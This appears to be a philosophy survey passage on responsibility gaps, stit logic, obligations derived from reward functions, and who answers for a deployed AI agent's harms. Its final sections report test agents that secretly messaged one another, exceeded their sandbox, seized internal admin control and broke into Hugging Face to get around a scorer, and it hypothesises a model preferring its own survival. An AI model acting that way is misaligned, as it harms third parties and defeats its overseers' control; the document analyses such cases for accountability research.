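The committee imposes the cut although all three members oppose it. Pettit concludes that none of them can be responsible for it. But if Ada had answered no to the question about the measures, the cut would have failed. She and the others could each have made their votes less likely to contribute to the cut by voting no on every question. There is again no void on Braham and van Hees's conditions, unless it is unreasonable to ask a member to vote against her own opinion. Duijf and Van De Putte prove more generally that procedures of this kind have no voids if the decision rule is monotonic, which roughly means that additional yes votes can't turn a yes into a no. Braham and van Hees had already objected in 2009 that philosophers were too quick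 to infer such shortfalls in individual responsibility.

Even without voids, people may be responsible for different things. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round. Braham and van Hees call this "fragmentation". They prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure can exclude both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome.

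### Reasoning as members of a team

Duijf (2022) models several conceptions of moral responsibility instead of defending a single one, and looks for the conditions that rule out responsibility voids. Elsewhere he has argued that it matters whether people are competing or cooperating. This distinction comes from theories of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed. In these theories, a competitor asks "What should I do?", while a cooperator first asks "What should we do?" and then does her part.

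Duijf argues that competition never produces a responsibility void. Suppose the members of a group all reasoned as individuals and the outcome was bad. If they were right to reason this way, they were not acting as a group, so the outcome may be tragic, but there is no collective responsibility to distribute and therefore no void. If they were wrong to reason this way, they are to blame.

Cooperation can produce a void, however. Two footballers, Clarice and Devin, have a chance to score. Clarice can pass left or right, Devin can run left or right, and they have no time to communicate. They will probably score if they choose the same side, whichever it is. She passes left, he runs right, and the team loses. Each can blame the other for choosing the wrong side or for expecting the wrong thing, and neither has the better case. An agreement or a well-known convention would have removed the void,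 because one of them would then have departed from it.

Justified mistakes about the world can have the same effect. Suppose two members of an appointments committee disagree about a candidate, and the committee therefore fails to hire an excellent researcher. The obvious person to blame is the member who misjudged the candidate, but nobody may be responsible if that member had good grounds for the mistake.

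Unlike the footballers, Whiff and Poof have only one best combination of actions. If they reason as a team, both conclude that they should push, and they do. If neither pushes, they must have reasoned as individuals, and on Duijf's view they are to blame if they ought to have cooperated. This diagnosis seems right, but it adds a duty to cooperate that the value function doesn't contain. The duty also needs a limit, since Whiff would do no good by pushing while Poof refuses to. Regan's own theory includes such a limit, because it requires each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating and to take everyone else's behaviour as given.

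### Two factories on a river

Jiang and Naumov (2025) study responsibility gaps in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, using a model without numerical values. A formula γ, the "deontic constraint", specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. Like the impersonal ought, it sorts outcomes without specifying who must act. If the agents violate γ, any agent who could have guaranteed γ is responsible for the violation, as in Ramírez Abarca's definition of passive causal responsibility.

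Their example, which they take from Joseph Halpern, concerns factories A and B on a river. It takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish. Suppose both factories dump everything they have at the same time:

| A's stock | B's stock | What γ requires | Responsible for the dead fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A doesn't dump | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | at most one of them dumps | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | neither dumps | nobody |

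When A dumped 20 kg and the other factory dumped 10 kg, only A could have guaranteed that the fish lived by not dumping. When each dumped 10 kg, either factory could have guaranteed it. When each dumped 20 kg, neither could, because the other factory's pollutant was enough to kill the fish.

The gap in the last row differs from Whiff and Poof's. If all that matters is whether the fish live, refraining dominates dumping for each factory, because refraining saves the fish if the other factory also refrains and makes no difference if the other dumps. Both factories therefore failed in a duty by dumping, yet nobody is responsible for the result. A bridge principle that requires a failed duty about the outcome itself doesn't help, because neither factory could have had a duty to see to it that the fish lived.

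Now let the factories decide in turn. A chooses first, and B knows what A has done:

| A | B | Fish | Responsible if they choose simultaneously | Responsible if A chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dumps | dumps | dead | nobody | nobody |
| dumps | doesn't dump | dead | nobody | nobody |
| doesn't dump | dumps | dead | nobody | B |
| doesn't dump | doesn't dump | alive | – | – |

If A has refrained, B can guarantee that the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps. This leaves two combinations, rather than three, in which the fish die and no one is responsible. Jiang and Naumov compare this with road traffic, where "give way" signs and the rule of priority to the right determine who decides first, so that a particular driver is responsible after an accident.

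The gap remains if A dumps. B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped too.

### Being responsible for the gap

A can at least guarantee that somebody will be responsible. If A refrains and the fish die anyway, B is to blame. So when A dumps, it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the dead fish. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, and they extend the idea step by step:

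- There is a gap of order 1 if the agents violate γ and nobody is responsible for the violation.
- An agent has responsibility of order k + 1 if there is a gap of order k and some action of that agent would have guaranteed that there was none.
- There is a gap of order k + 1 if there is a gap of order k and nobody has responsibility of order k + 1.

Suppose a third factory, C, chooses last, and all three have 20 kg:

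| What happens | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A and B refrain, C dumps | C | 1 |
| A refrains, B dumps | B | 2 |
| A dumps | A | 3 |

The orders also apply to ordinary institutions. If a member of a conference's programme committee doesn't review a paper assigned to him, he is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper to anybody, she has second-order responsibility for it. If she was ill and nobody had replaced her, there is a second-order gap.

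Jiang and Naumov prove that with n agents who each act once, in a fixed order, there is never a gap of order n, provided some combination of actions satisfies γ. The proof works backwards from the last agent:

1. Choose a combination of actions that satisfies γ. If all n agents follow it, there is no violation.
2. Suppose we have shown that, if the first k + 1 agents follow it, any violation leaves somebody with responsibility of order n − k − 1 or lower.
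3. Now suppose only the first k agents follow it. Agent k + 1 could have followed it too, and so could have guaranteed that there was no gap of order n − k − 1.
4. If there is such a gap, agent k + 1 therefore has responsibility of order n − k. If there isn't, either γ holds or somebody has responsibility of a lower order.
5. Repeating the step down to k = 0 shows that every violation leaves somebody with responsibility of order n or lower.

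Shi's earlier result, for games in which the same agent may act several times, guarantees this only at order 2ⁿ − 1 when we apply it to such a procedure, which for three factories means order 7 instead of order 3. Often a lower order is enough. For example, if A has 20 kg and B and C have 10 kg each, the fish die when A dumps or when both B and C do. B and C are both responsible if they dump and A refrains, and A has second-order responsibility if A dumps, so there is no second-order gap.

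Someone designing a procedure may want to know in advance whether order d is enough. Checking every combination of actions works for three factories, but 40 agents with two actions each have about a trillion combinations. For d = 1, the question is whether, for all actions the agents might take, either γ holds or there is an agent with an action such that, for all actions of the later agents, γ would have held. This question has the pattern "for all, there is, for all", and each further order adds two more steps. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π_{2d+1}-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem about logical formulas with 2d + 1 such alternating steps, starting with "for all". Computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient general method for such problems.

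A more basic doubt is whether we should look for higher-order responsibility at all. When A dumps its 20 kg, A kills the fish by itself, so blaming A for the lack of a culprit seems roundabout. We could instead use the weaker clause that Ramírez Abarca considers, and hold α responsible for φ if [α]φ ∧ ◇¬φ is true. If agents act in turn and chance plays no part, exactly one agent meets this condition for each violation. An acceptable outcome is possible at the start and impossible at the end, so some agent's action must have made it impossible. The other agents don't meet the condition, because earlier ones didn't guarantee the violation and later ones couldn't avoid it.

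The verdict on A is more natural under this definition, but A is then responsible even if B was determined to dump anyway. A defender of the stricter clause will object that A could not have saved the fish. We can accommodate that objection by appealing to higher-order responsibility, but only by blaming A for something else.

Avoiding a responsibility gap can make harm more likely. A director who replaces a careful committee with one reckless official ensures that someone will be to blame for a failure, but she also makes failure more likely. If she keeps the committee and it fails in a way for which no member is responsible, she may have second-order responsibility for the failure, even though she chose the better procedure.

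### How closing a gap can spread responsibility

Jiang and Naumov's companion paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), examines what else changes when agents decide in turn. They call it diffusion when two or more agents are responsible for the same violation, like the factories with 10 kg each. Diffusion can be harmful even though it leaves more people to hold to account, because each can blame the others and bystanders may leave it to somebody else to act.

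Ann, Bob and Charles are entering a salsa competition. At the opening, a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour, and each of them has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose independently and turn up in three different colours, so the judges disqualify them. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, and nobody's choice alone guaranteed the disqualification, so there is a gap even under the weaker clause. The order in which they dress makes a difference:

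| Order | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | nobody | gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | no gap, but diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | no gap, but diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | neither |

Sometimes a responsibility gap remains whichever agent decides first. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose an innocent prisoner applies and the board refuses. The governor can't overrule the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused. The same problem arises if the governor decides first. Second-order responsibility closes this gap, because the board could have supported the application, which would have left the governor responsible for any refusal.

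Having agents choose in turn also cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when everybody chooses at once, because two agents who could each have guaranteed an acceptable outcome then can both still do so.

Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a procedure is free of gaps is Π₃-complete, and deciding whether it is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete. Deciding whether it is free of both is only Π₂-complete, although one would expect this to be at least as hard as checking for gaps alone. Their proof suggests why. In any course of the decision, if someone acting after the first agent who can guarantee an acceptable outcome could still affect whether the outcome is acceptable, both might end up responsible. To exclude diffusion, the first agent's choice must therefore settle whether the outcome is acceptable. In the last row of the salsa table, that agent is always Ann.

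So a procedure in which every violation has exactly one culprit must give some agent the decisive say on every possible course of events. According to Jiang and Naumov, Naumov and Tao found something similar for decisions made over several rounds in which everybody acts at once. With perfect information, the gap-free procedures are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which there is always a step where one agent can guarantee either result. The dictator need not be the same person each time, so the requirement is easier to accept than an ordinary dictatorship. But it still rules out institutions such as clemency by joint consent, where we may want two people to agree because neither should decide alone.

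### Does it help to blame the group?

One might hold the group responsible rather than any individual. Whiff and Poof had a group duty to push both buttons and could have done so, but they didn't. If we apply the bridge principle to the pair, the pair is to blame.

In its simplest form, this answer is uninformative. If the agents' choices together determine the outcome, the group of all the agents can guarantee any possible outcome, so it is responsible for every bad outcome that was avoidable. But saying that the group could have prevented an outcome then means only that the outcome was avoidable, which we knew before we asked who was responsible.

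The usual definition is more informative, because under it only the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome is to blame. When A refrains and B and C dump 20 kg each, this group consists of B and C. Jiang and Naumov object that this again spreads responsibility over two factories, whereas only B has second-order responsibility. A worse problem is that the group can include a factory that did exactly what it ought to have done. Suppose A and B have 20 kg each and choose at the same time, and only A dumps. Neither alone could have guaranteed that the fish lived, so the smallest group that could have done so includes B, which refrained. In the salsa case, there are two smallest groups, Ann with Bob and Ann with Charles, and the definition doesn't determine which is to blame.

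Pettit gives a practical reason for holding groups responsible. If a group escapes blame whenever none of its members is to blame, people can organize themselves so that nobody ever answers for the harm they do together. The same reason applies when some members are responsible but their responsibility falls short of the harm, as seems to be the case in disasters Da Silva discusses, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

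This is a good argument for blaming a company, which can pay compensation, change its voting rules and dismiss its managers. Such a group can have duties of its own and respond when others point out that it has failed to meet them. The argument is much less convincing for Whiff and Poof, who have no common funds or procedures and can't talk to each other. We can only tell each of them that he should have pushed, but neither had a duty to push unless he also had a duty to cooperate.

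## Obligations derived from an AI agent's reward function

So far we have made up the values of histories to suit each example, but engineers who build AI agents by reinforcement learning have to write such values down. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that selects an action in every situation. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible. Stit logicians derive duties from a value function, so we can ask which duties follow from a reward function.

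Work on this question began with self-driving cars. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) applies Horty's dominance-based ought to a controller that lets a car join and leave a motorway. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) replaces dominance with expected value and calls the result "expected act utilitarianism". *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses this logic to restrict which policies an agent may learn.

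### From a decision process to a tree

Engineers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward R(s) for entering state s. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. We can turn such a process into a stit model as follows:

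1. The starting state becomes the first moment of the tree.
2. Each action available in a state becomes an option at the corresponding moment.
3. Each state that the action may lead to becomes a later moment, with the same probability as before.
4. Each complete run of the process becomes a history h, with Value(h) = Σ γᵗR(sₜ), where sₜ is the state at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

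A tree can't loop back, so each time a process returns to a state, that visit becomes a separate moment in the tree. Makarova and Abbas don't represent other agents separately. Pedestrians and other drivers affect only the probabilities.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a collision. The long route is safe and earns 5. Leaving discounting aside for the moment, we can compare two penalties for a collision:

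| History | Route | Probability on that route | Value, penalty 100 | Value, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | short, delivers | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| r₂ | short, collides | 0.1 | −100 | −20 |
| r₃ | long, delivers | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In expected act utilitarianism, as with the belief-based ought, the optimal options are those with the highest expected value. The agent ought to see to whatever all the optimal options guarantee. We write this ought as ⊗αφ to distinguish it from Horty's ⊙αφ. The long route is worth 5. With a penalty of 100, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot ought to take the long route. With a penalty of 20, the short route is worth 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot ought to take it instead. The duty changes at a penalty of 40, where both routes are worth 5.

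The three histories have the same order in both cases, and an order alone settles too little about what an agent ought to do under risk. Horty's definition gives the robot no duty to take either route, because neither dominates the other. The impersonal ought favours the short route in both cases, since r₁ is the only best history. With a penalty of 100, ranking options by expected value implies that the robot ought to take the long route, although it ought to be that the robot takes the short one. Horty's definition guarantees that an agent never has a duty to bring about what ought not to be, but ranking options by expected value does not.

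When there are further choices to come, the expected value of an option K at a moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m, K) × (R(m′) + γ max Q(K′)),

where the sum runs over the moments m′ to which K may lead, and the maximum is over the agent's options K′ at m′. This is the equation that Richard Bellman's method for solving decision processes uses. A policy that is optimal in the original process is therefore also optimal in the tree, and the obligations are whatever such a policy guarantees.

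Using the maximum in the formula means assuming that the agent will choose well later. Professor Procrastinate therefore ought to accept the book review, because accepting is worth max(10, 0) = 10 and declining is worth only 5. This is the possibilist's answer, and it applies to machines too. A half-trained robot that hasn't learned to slow down may still have a derived duty to enter a narrow street, even if it can drive down it safely only by slowing down.

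The discount factor γ can also change a duty. Suppose the penalty is 50, so that the short route is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and the long route, worth 5, is better. If the long route takes three more steps and γ is 0.9, its reward shrinks to 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6, and the robot ought to take the short route instead. Engineers often include a discount factor partly to keep sums over endless runs finite. It is strange for a number chosen for this reason to determine how much danger a robot ought to accept.

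The probabilities come from the engineers' model. Makarova and Abbas name *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* as the closest earlier work in stit theory, but in that paper the probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs. In both approaches, a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong duty. If the engineers put the risk of collision at 4% instead of 10%, the short route is worth 9.6 − 4 = 5.6 even with a penalty of 100, so the robot ought to take it.

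### Finding out what a reward function demands

Real systems are too complex for anyone to work out their duties from a table with three rows. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore wrote programs, called model checkers, that compute the optimal actions in a state and then test whether all of them guarantee φ. Engineers can use the results to find out what obligations a system's reward function implies before they deploy the system.

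In the motorway example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that the car had an obligation never to collide only after it had safely abandoned the attempt to join the motorway, although one would expect it to have that obligation from the start. Before that, another driver could hit it whatever it did, so it could not guarantee that there would be no collision. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group of drivers.

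They then changed the model so that a collision could occur only if their car refused to yield and the other car drove aggressively. When yielding had a high enough weight (the equivalent of a reward), the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. With different weights, refusing to yield also became optimal, so the obligation disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively, meaning it had no duty not to. More weight on caution isn't always better, because when the weights favoured cautious cruising, the car lost its permission to leave the motorway early, which an ambulance might need.

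Designers can also search for obligations they hadn't thought of. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, the designer of a nurse robot checks that it ought to help a patient, and is then surprised to find that it also ought to make sure there is at least a 40% chance that it speeds away afterwards. But even limiting the length of the formulas can leave more than 100,000, most of them trivial. One randomly generated obligation concerned the probability of staying inside a wall that the agent could not enter.

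To find more useful formulas, they built a tool that learns from a designer's ratings which obligations she finds interesting. They tried it with four graduate students on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. After 30 ratings from each student, the tool suggested ten obligations, which the student rated along with ten random ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the suggestions averaged 66 and the random formulas 13. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and the grid, as they admit, has no ethical content. A designer may also not find the most dangerous obligation interesting.

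A model checker of this kind calculates the best policy for the reward, which may differ from the policy the system has learned. If training stopped too early, the robot may take the short route even though the long one would earn more reward. Engineers would have to check the trained policy separately to find this out.

An agent's obligations can also change after it makes a mistake. Suppose a robot ought eventually to deliver a parcel, but takes a wrong turning. Delivery may still be possible, but it may now reduce the robot's total reward so much that the best course is to return to the depot. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that an obligation to bring something about at the next step persists if the agent acts optimally, and show that it may otherwise lapse. An engineer therefore needs to check what the system ought to do after a mistake, as well as at the start.

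### When the reward is wrong

The main objection to deriving duties from rewards is that the reward may be wrong. On this definition, an agent that always acts optimally for its reward always meets its obligations. If a robot received a reward of 10 for every parcel it stole and nothing for anything else, it would have a derived obligation to steal.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas don't claim that such obligations are morally binding. They say that designers embed ethical and social values in a utility function without stating them, and that the logic is meant to make these values explicit. They add that expected act utilitarianism, despite its name, isn't committed to any ethical theory. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that ⊗αφ expresses only what follows from a given set of rewards. We need another argument to show that anyone ought to act on them.

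An agent that meets all its derived obligations may still act wrongly. Suppose a collision has an impersonal value of −100 once harm to pedestrians is counted, but the delivery company sets the penalty at 20 to match the cost of repairs. The robot should take the long route according to the impersonal values, but ought to take the short one according to its own reward. On the short route, it hits somebody on one trip in ten, yet meets all its derived obligations on every trip. The stit model doesn't reveal the mistake, because the value function assigns numbers to histories in both cases. Whether those numbers measure how good the histories are or what they cost the company depends on where the numbers came from.

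An agent's ranking may also differ from an impersonal one by giving special weight to the agent's own actions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, makes a self-driving car responsible only for avoiding accidents in which it is involved. If the car brakes repeatedly, the car behind it can brake too and be hit by a third car. In a ranking based only on the self-driving car's own collisions, this outcome could be as good as one with no accident.

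Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that the rules allow cars to facilitate accidents between others. They argue that the rules let a car refrain from refraining from such conduct, which by a theorem of stit logic is the same as doing it. The conclusion is plausible, but the formula covers only a car that guarantees the accident. Braking usually just makes the accident more likely, because the other drivers might react in time. Similarly, the gunman did not meet the definition of "seeing to it" because the wind might have blown his bullet off course.

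A designer could try to make the reward equal to impersonal value. The derived duties would then be as well founded as the ranking. But because the ranking is impersonal, they would not include a special duty to keep one's own promises or a constraint against killing one person to prevent two killings. The designer would also have to know how bad a collision is compared with a late parcel, which she can't derive from the logic.

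### Obligations as separate constraints

Designers can reply that the reward need not contain all of an agent's obligations, because they can use the reward for the agent's task and impose the obligations as separate constraints. Makarova and Abbas describe a home-care robot that gets more reward the sooner it has reminded somebody to take her medication, helped her shower and made breakfast. But on most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas think it is easier to state these rules in a logic than to find rewards that strike the right balance.

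For the delivery robot, we might require that it deliver the parcel without a collision with probability at least 0.95. The short route then fails, whatever the penalty for a collision. A higher reward can't outweigh the requirement either. If an urgent parcel raises the reward for the short route from 10 to 30, and the penalty is 100, the expected value rises to 27 − 10 = 17. An agent guided only by the reward ought then to take the short route, but the requirement still excludes it.

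Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and at 0.9 the short route would be allowed. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often base such numbers on the failure rates of components and a broader case for what is acceptable. Numbers chosen this way aren't arbitrary, but they still depend on a judgement about acceptable risk. A threshold for each trip also doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that makes 20 independent trips, each with a 5% risk of collision, has a 64% chance of at least one collision.

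To find a good policy that meets a constraint, Makarova and Abbas adapt a standard method called policy improvement:

1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement.
2. In a given state, calculate for each action the probability of meeting the requirement from there, if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below the threshold.
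4. Of the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected reward, and change the policy if this improves it.
5. Go through the states in this way until no further change is an improvement.

They prove that this procedure ends with a policy that meets the requirement and is locally optimal, which means that no permitted change in a single state would earn more reward. The procedure must stop because there are finitely many policies and every change is an improvement, so no policy can recur. It may still miss a much better policy if reaching that policy requires changing the agent's action in several states at once.

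The proof also assumes that any change passing the test in step 3 will preserve the requirement from the starting state, but it may not. Suppose the robot first has to cross a yard, where it has a 10% risk of collision whatever it does, and then chooses a route. The threshold is 0.9 and the penalty is 20. If the robot takes the long route, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the initial policy is acceptable. At the junction, the short route succeeds with probability 0.9, so it passes the test, and the robot switches because this route earns more. But the probability of success from the start is now 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold. The rest of the argument works if the procedure recalculates the probability from the starting state before accepting any change.

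Makarova and Abbas tested the method on two problems small enough that they could find the best policy by checking every one. In a problem with four states, the agent had to reach a target with probability at least 0.4. The method found the best policy, which had a value of 71.05. In a six-state problem about a robot on a grid, the required probability was 0.3. The method stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, although the best acceptable policy had a value of 78.71.

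They then let the procedure choose some permitted actions at random to help it escape such dead ends. In a harder task on the same grid, where the robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the best setting led to the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. These tests show that the method can work, but a system with millions of states would be much harder. Even in the four-state problem, the procedure needed nine steps to confirm a policy it had found after four.

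The constraints also raise a philosophical difficulty, because obligations in stit logic are supposed to come from values, but these constraints don't come from the robot's reward. Makarova and Abbas suggest that the constraints come from a second, unwritten "deontic" reward, and that satisfying the obligation means acting optimally for this reward.

A threshold doesn't fit this picture well. Let n and c be the deontic values of a safe trip and a collision. A safe route is worth n, and a route with a 5% risk of collision is worth 0.95n + 0.05c. If a threshold of 0.95 makes both routes acceptable, both should be optimal, so n must equal c. That makes every route optimal, however dangerous. To avoid this, the deontic reward would have to depend on the route itself, for example by giving 1 to every history on an acceptable route and 0 to all others. But then we would need to know which routes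 were acceptable before assigning the values.

Makarova and Abbas notice a similar circularity. They suspect that rewards given state by state can't capture all such requirements. If so, the deontic values must belong to whole histories, and we need a logical rule to assign them. They acknowledge that this seems to make the second reward unnecessary, contrary to the premise that obligations derive from utilities. The designers' reply is therefore good engineering, but it gives up on deriving all of an agent's duties from a ranking.

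The constraints could instead come from people's conduct. Scheutz and Little have an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in which states. Designers then don't have to write out every rule, and forcing the agent to take the obligatory actions leaves it far fewer possibilities to explore. But the agent can also learn the experts' bad habits. If couriers always take the short route, a robot may learn that taking it is obligatory.

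A formal constraint is not always enough to represent a norm either. In a dissertation on reinforcement learning and normative reasoning, Neufeld argues that agents can fall short of complying with norms even when they learn under constraints in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a system behaves over time. One problem, as in the example of Anne's missed flight, is that some duties apply only after another has been violated. "Don't collide, and if you do, stop and call for help" includes such a duty. If we require every run to satisfy both parts, a run with a collision fails whether or not the robot stops. We need a separate way to rank a run in which the robot collides and calls for help above one in which it collides and doesn't.

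### Do language models rank outcomes?

We know the delivery robot's reward function. Developers don't give large language models a table of values for possible futures, however, and a model's answers may not reflect any stable ranking. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no value function fits its choices, so we can't derive its obligations from one.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) investigates whether language models merely parrot opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. It presents each model with choices across many scenarios and tests whether a consistent utility function can represent the model's stated preferences. Its main finding is that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

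If a model's choices came close to a ranking over many outcomes, that would be hard to explain as an accident. With three outcomes there are three pairs to choose between, and 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them correspond to a ranking, so a model that chose at random would appear consistent three times out of four. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and only about one pattern in ten million corresponds to a ranking.

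But consistent answers may not reflect the model's own aims. A model could have learned from its training text how people usually rank such outcomes and repeat that ranking when asked. To find out whether the ranking is stable, we should vary the wording, the order of the options and the role we tell the model to play. If its choice between two outcomes reverses when we list them in the opposite order, we learn little about which one it prefers. We should also compare its answers with what it does when it can act, because a model might say it prefers a safe route and then direct a robot down the dangerous one.

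Expected act utilitarianism also requires more than a stable order of outcomes, so *Utility Engineering* proposes to test whether a model's utilities have the expected utility property, which concerns choices between uncertain prospects. If a model values three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, it should be indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and an even chance of the other two. If it always prefers the certain outcome, the numbers may still describe how it ranks outcomes, but we can't use them to calculate what it ought to do under risk.

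A model could pass all these tests without ranking outcomes by impersonal value. It might rank a future in which engineers shut down another system above an otherwise identical one in which they shut down the model itself. That ordering would be agent-relative, however coherent the model's choices were. A model without this bias could still be consistently wrong, for example by giving no weight to animal suffering.

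*Utility Engineering* calls changing a model's utilities "utility control", and warns that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough as AI systems become more autonomous. If so, constraining what an agent does may leave a bad ranking of outcomes in place. But to replace that ranking, developers need to know what the new one should be, and the paper also warns against putting off the question of which values an AI should have.

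## Who is responsible for what a deployed AI agent does

Giving an AI agent better values is one way to prevent harm, but somebody also has to decide whether to let it act. So when a deployed agent does something harmful, we can examine both the company's choice to run the agent and the agent's own later choice.

### The company chooses first

Suppose a company has built an agent that does office work. At moment m, the company can release the agent as it is, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. If the company releases it as it is, the agent reaches a later moment m₁, at which it lacks information it needs for a task. It can report the problem or break into another firm's system to get the information. The safeguards would always prevent a break-in but would make the agent slower.

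| History | What the company does | What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | releases it as it is | reports the problem | 10 |
| u₂ | releases it as it is | breaks in | −50 |
| u₃ | releases it with safeguards | reports the problem | 8 |
| u₄ | withholds it | nothing | 0 |

Let b stand for "the agent breaks into another firm's system", and suppose that u₂ comes about. By Ramírez Abarca's definitions, the company is not actively responsible for b, because its choice also left u₁ open. It is passively responsible, because either of its other options would have ruled b out. This holds whether we treat what happens at m₁ as a choice or as chance, so the company can't escape passive responsibility by saying that the agent made the decision.

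There is no responsibility gap whether or not the deployed AI counts as an agent in the logical sense. If it does, it is actively responsible for b at m₁, because it guaranteed a break-in when it could have guaranteed that there was none. Responsibility is then diffused over the company and the agent. If the AI is only a mechanism, the company alone is responsible.

However, passive responsibility is a weak basis for blame. To be passively and knowingly responsible, the company need only know that it isn't ruling out a break-in, and most developers know this about anything they release. Under Ramírez Abarca's axioms, a company that intends to release the agent as it is, and knows beforehand that this won't rule out a break-in, also intends not to rule one out. This puts a company that takes a one-in-a-million risk in the same category as one that expects a break-in.

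To distinguish the two, we have to ask what the company ought to have done. On Horty's definition, releasing the agent with safeguards dominates withholding it, but neither way of releasing it dominates the other. The company therefore has a duty to release the agent but no duty to add safeguards, however great the risk. Expected value gives a more sensible answer. If p is the probability that the agent will break in without safeguards, releasing it as it is has an expected value of

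10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p.

Releasing the agent with safeguards is worth 8, so the company ought to add them if p exceeds 1/30, or about 3.3%. If the company thinks the risk is 1%, releasing the agent as it is has an expected value of 9.4, and the company violates no belief-based duty by doing so, even if the agent breaks in. If the company thinks the risk is 10%, the expected value falls to 4, and the company ought to add the safeguards.

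The company doesn't make the choice at m₁, so it can't lower p by assuming that the agent will do what it ought to do. Professor Procrastinate could perhaps assume that he would later choose the best option, because that choice was his own.

Now suppose the company believes the risk is 1%, but unread test results in its files support an estimate of 10%. Like the lazy doctor, it had an earlier duty to find out. Leaving costs aside, its blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula is 0.01 if we use its own estimate and 0.1 if we use the one it should have had.

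### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, models and data. OpenAI had not released the agents to the public, and the research model behind most of the activity was not meant for public release. But OpenAI still faced the first of the two choices, because it had to decide whether to run the agents and how well to contain them.

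OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the test measured how well models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and relied on an isolated environment. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

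Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the permitted method, and they attacked another company to get around that check, which OpenAI did not have in place.

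OpenAI's report also shows what people at the company knew beforehand:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that they did not have to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took the service offline |
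| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and to connect them with the intrusion |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

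### Three verdicts on one event

One verdict is that the intrusion ought not to have happened. On 7 July there were still possible histories in which OpenAI learned what it wanted to know without anyone breaking into anything. If the best histories were all among these, O¬b was true. We have to make this judgement as of a moment before the intrusion, when b was not yet settled. The judgement doesn't identify anyone who should have acted.

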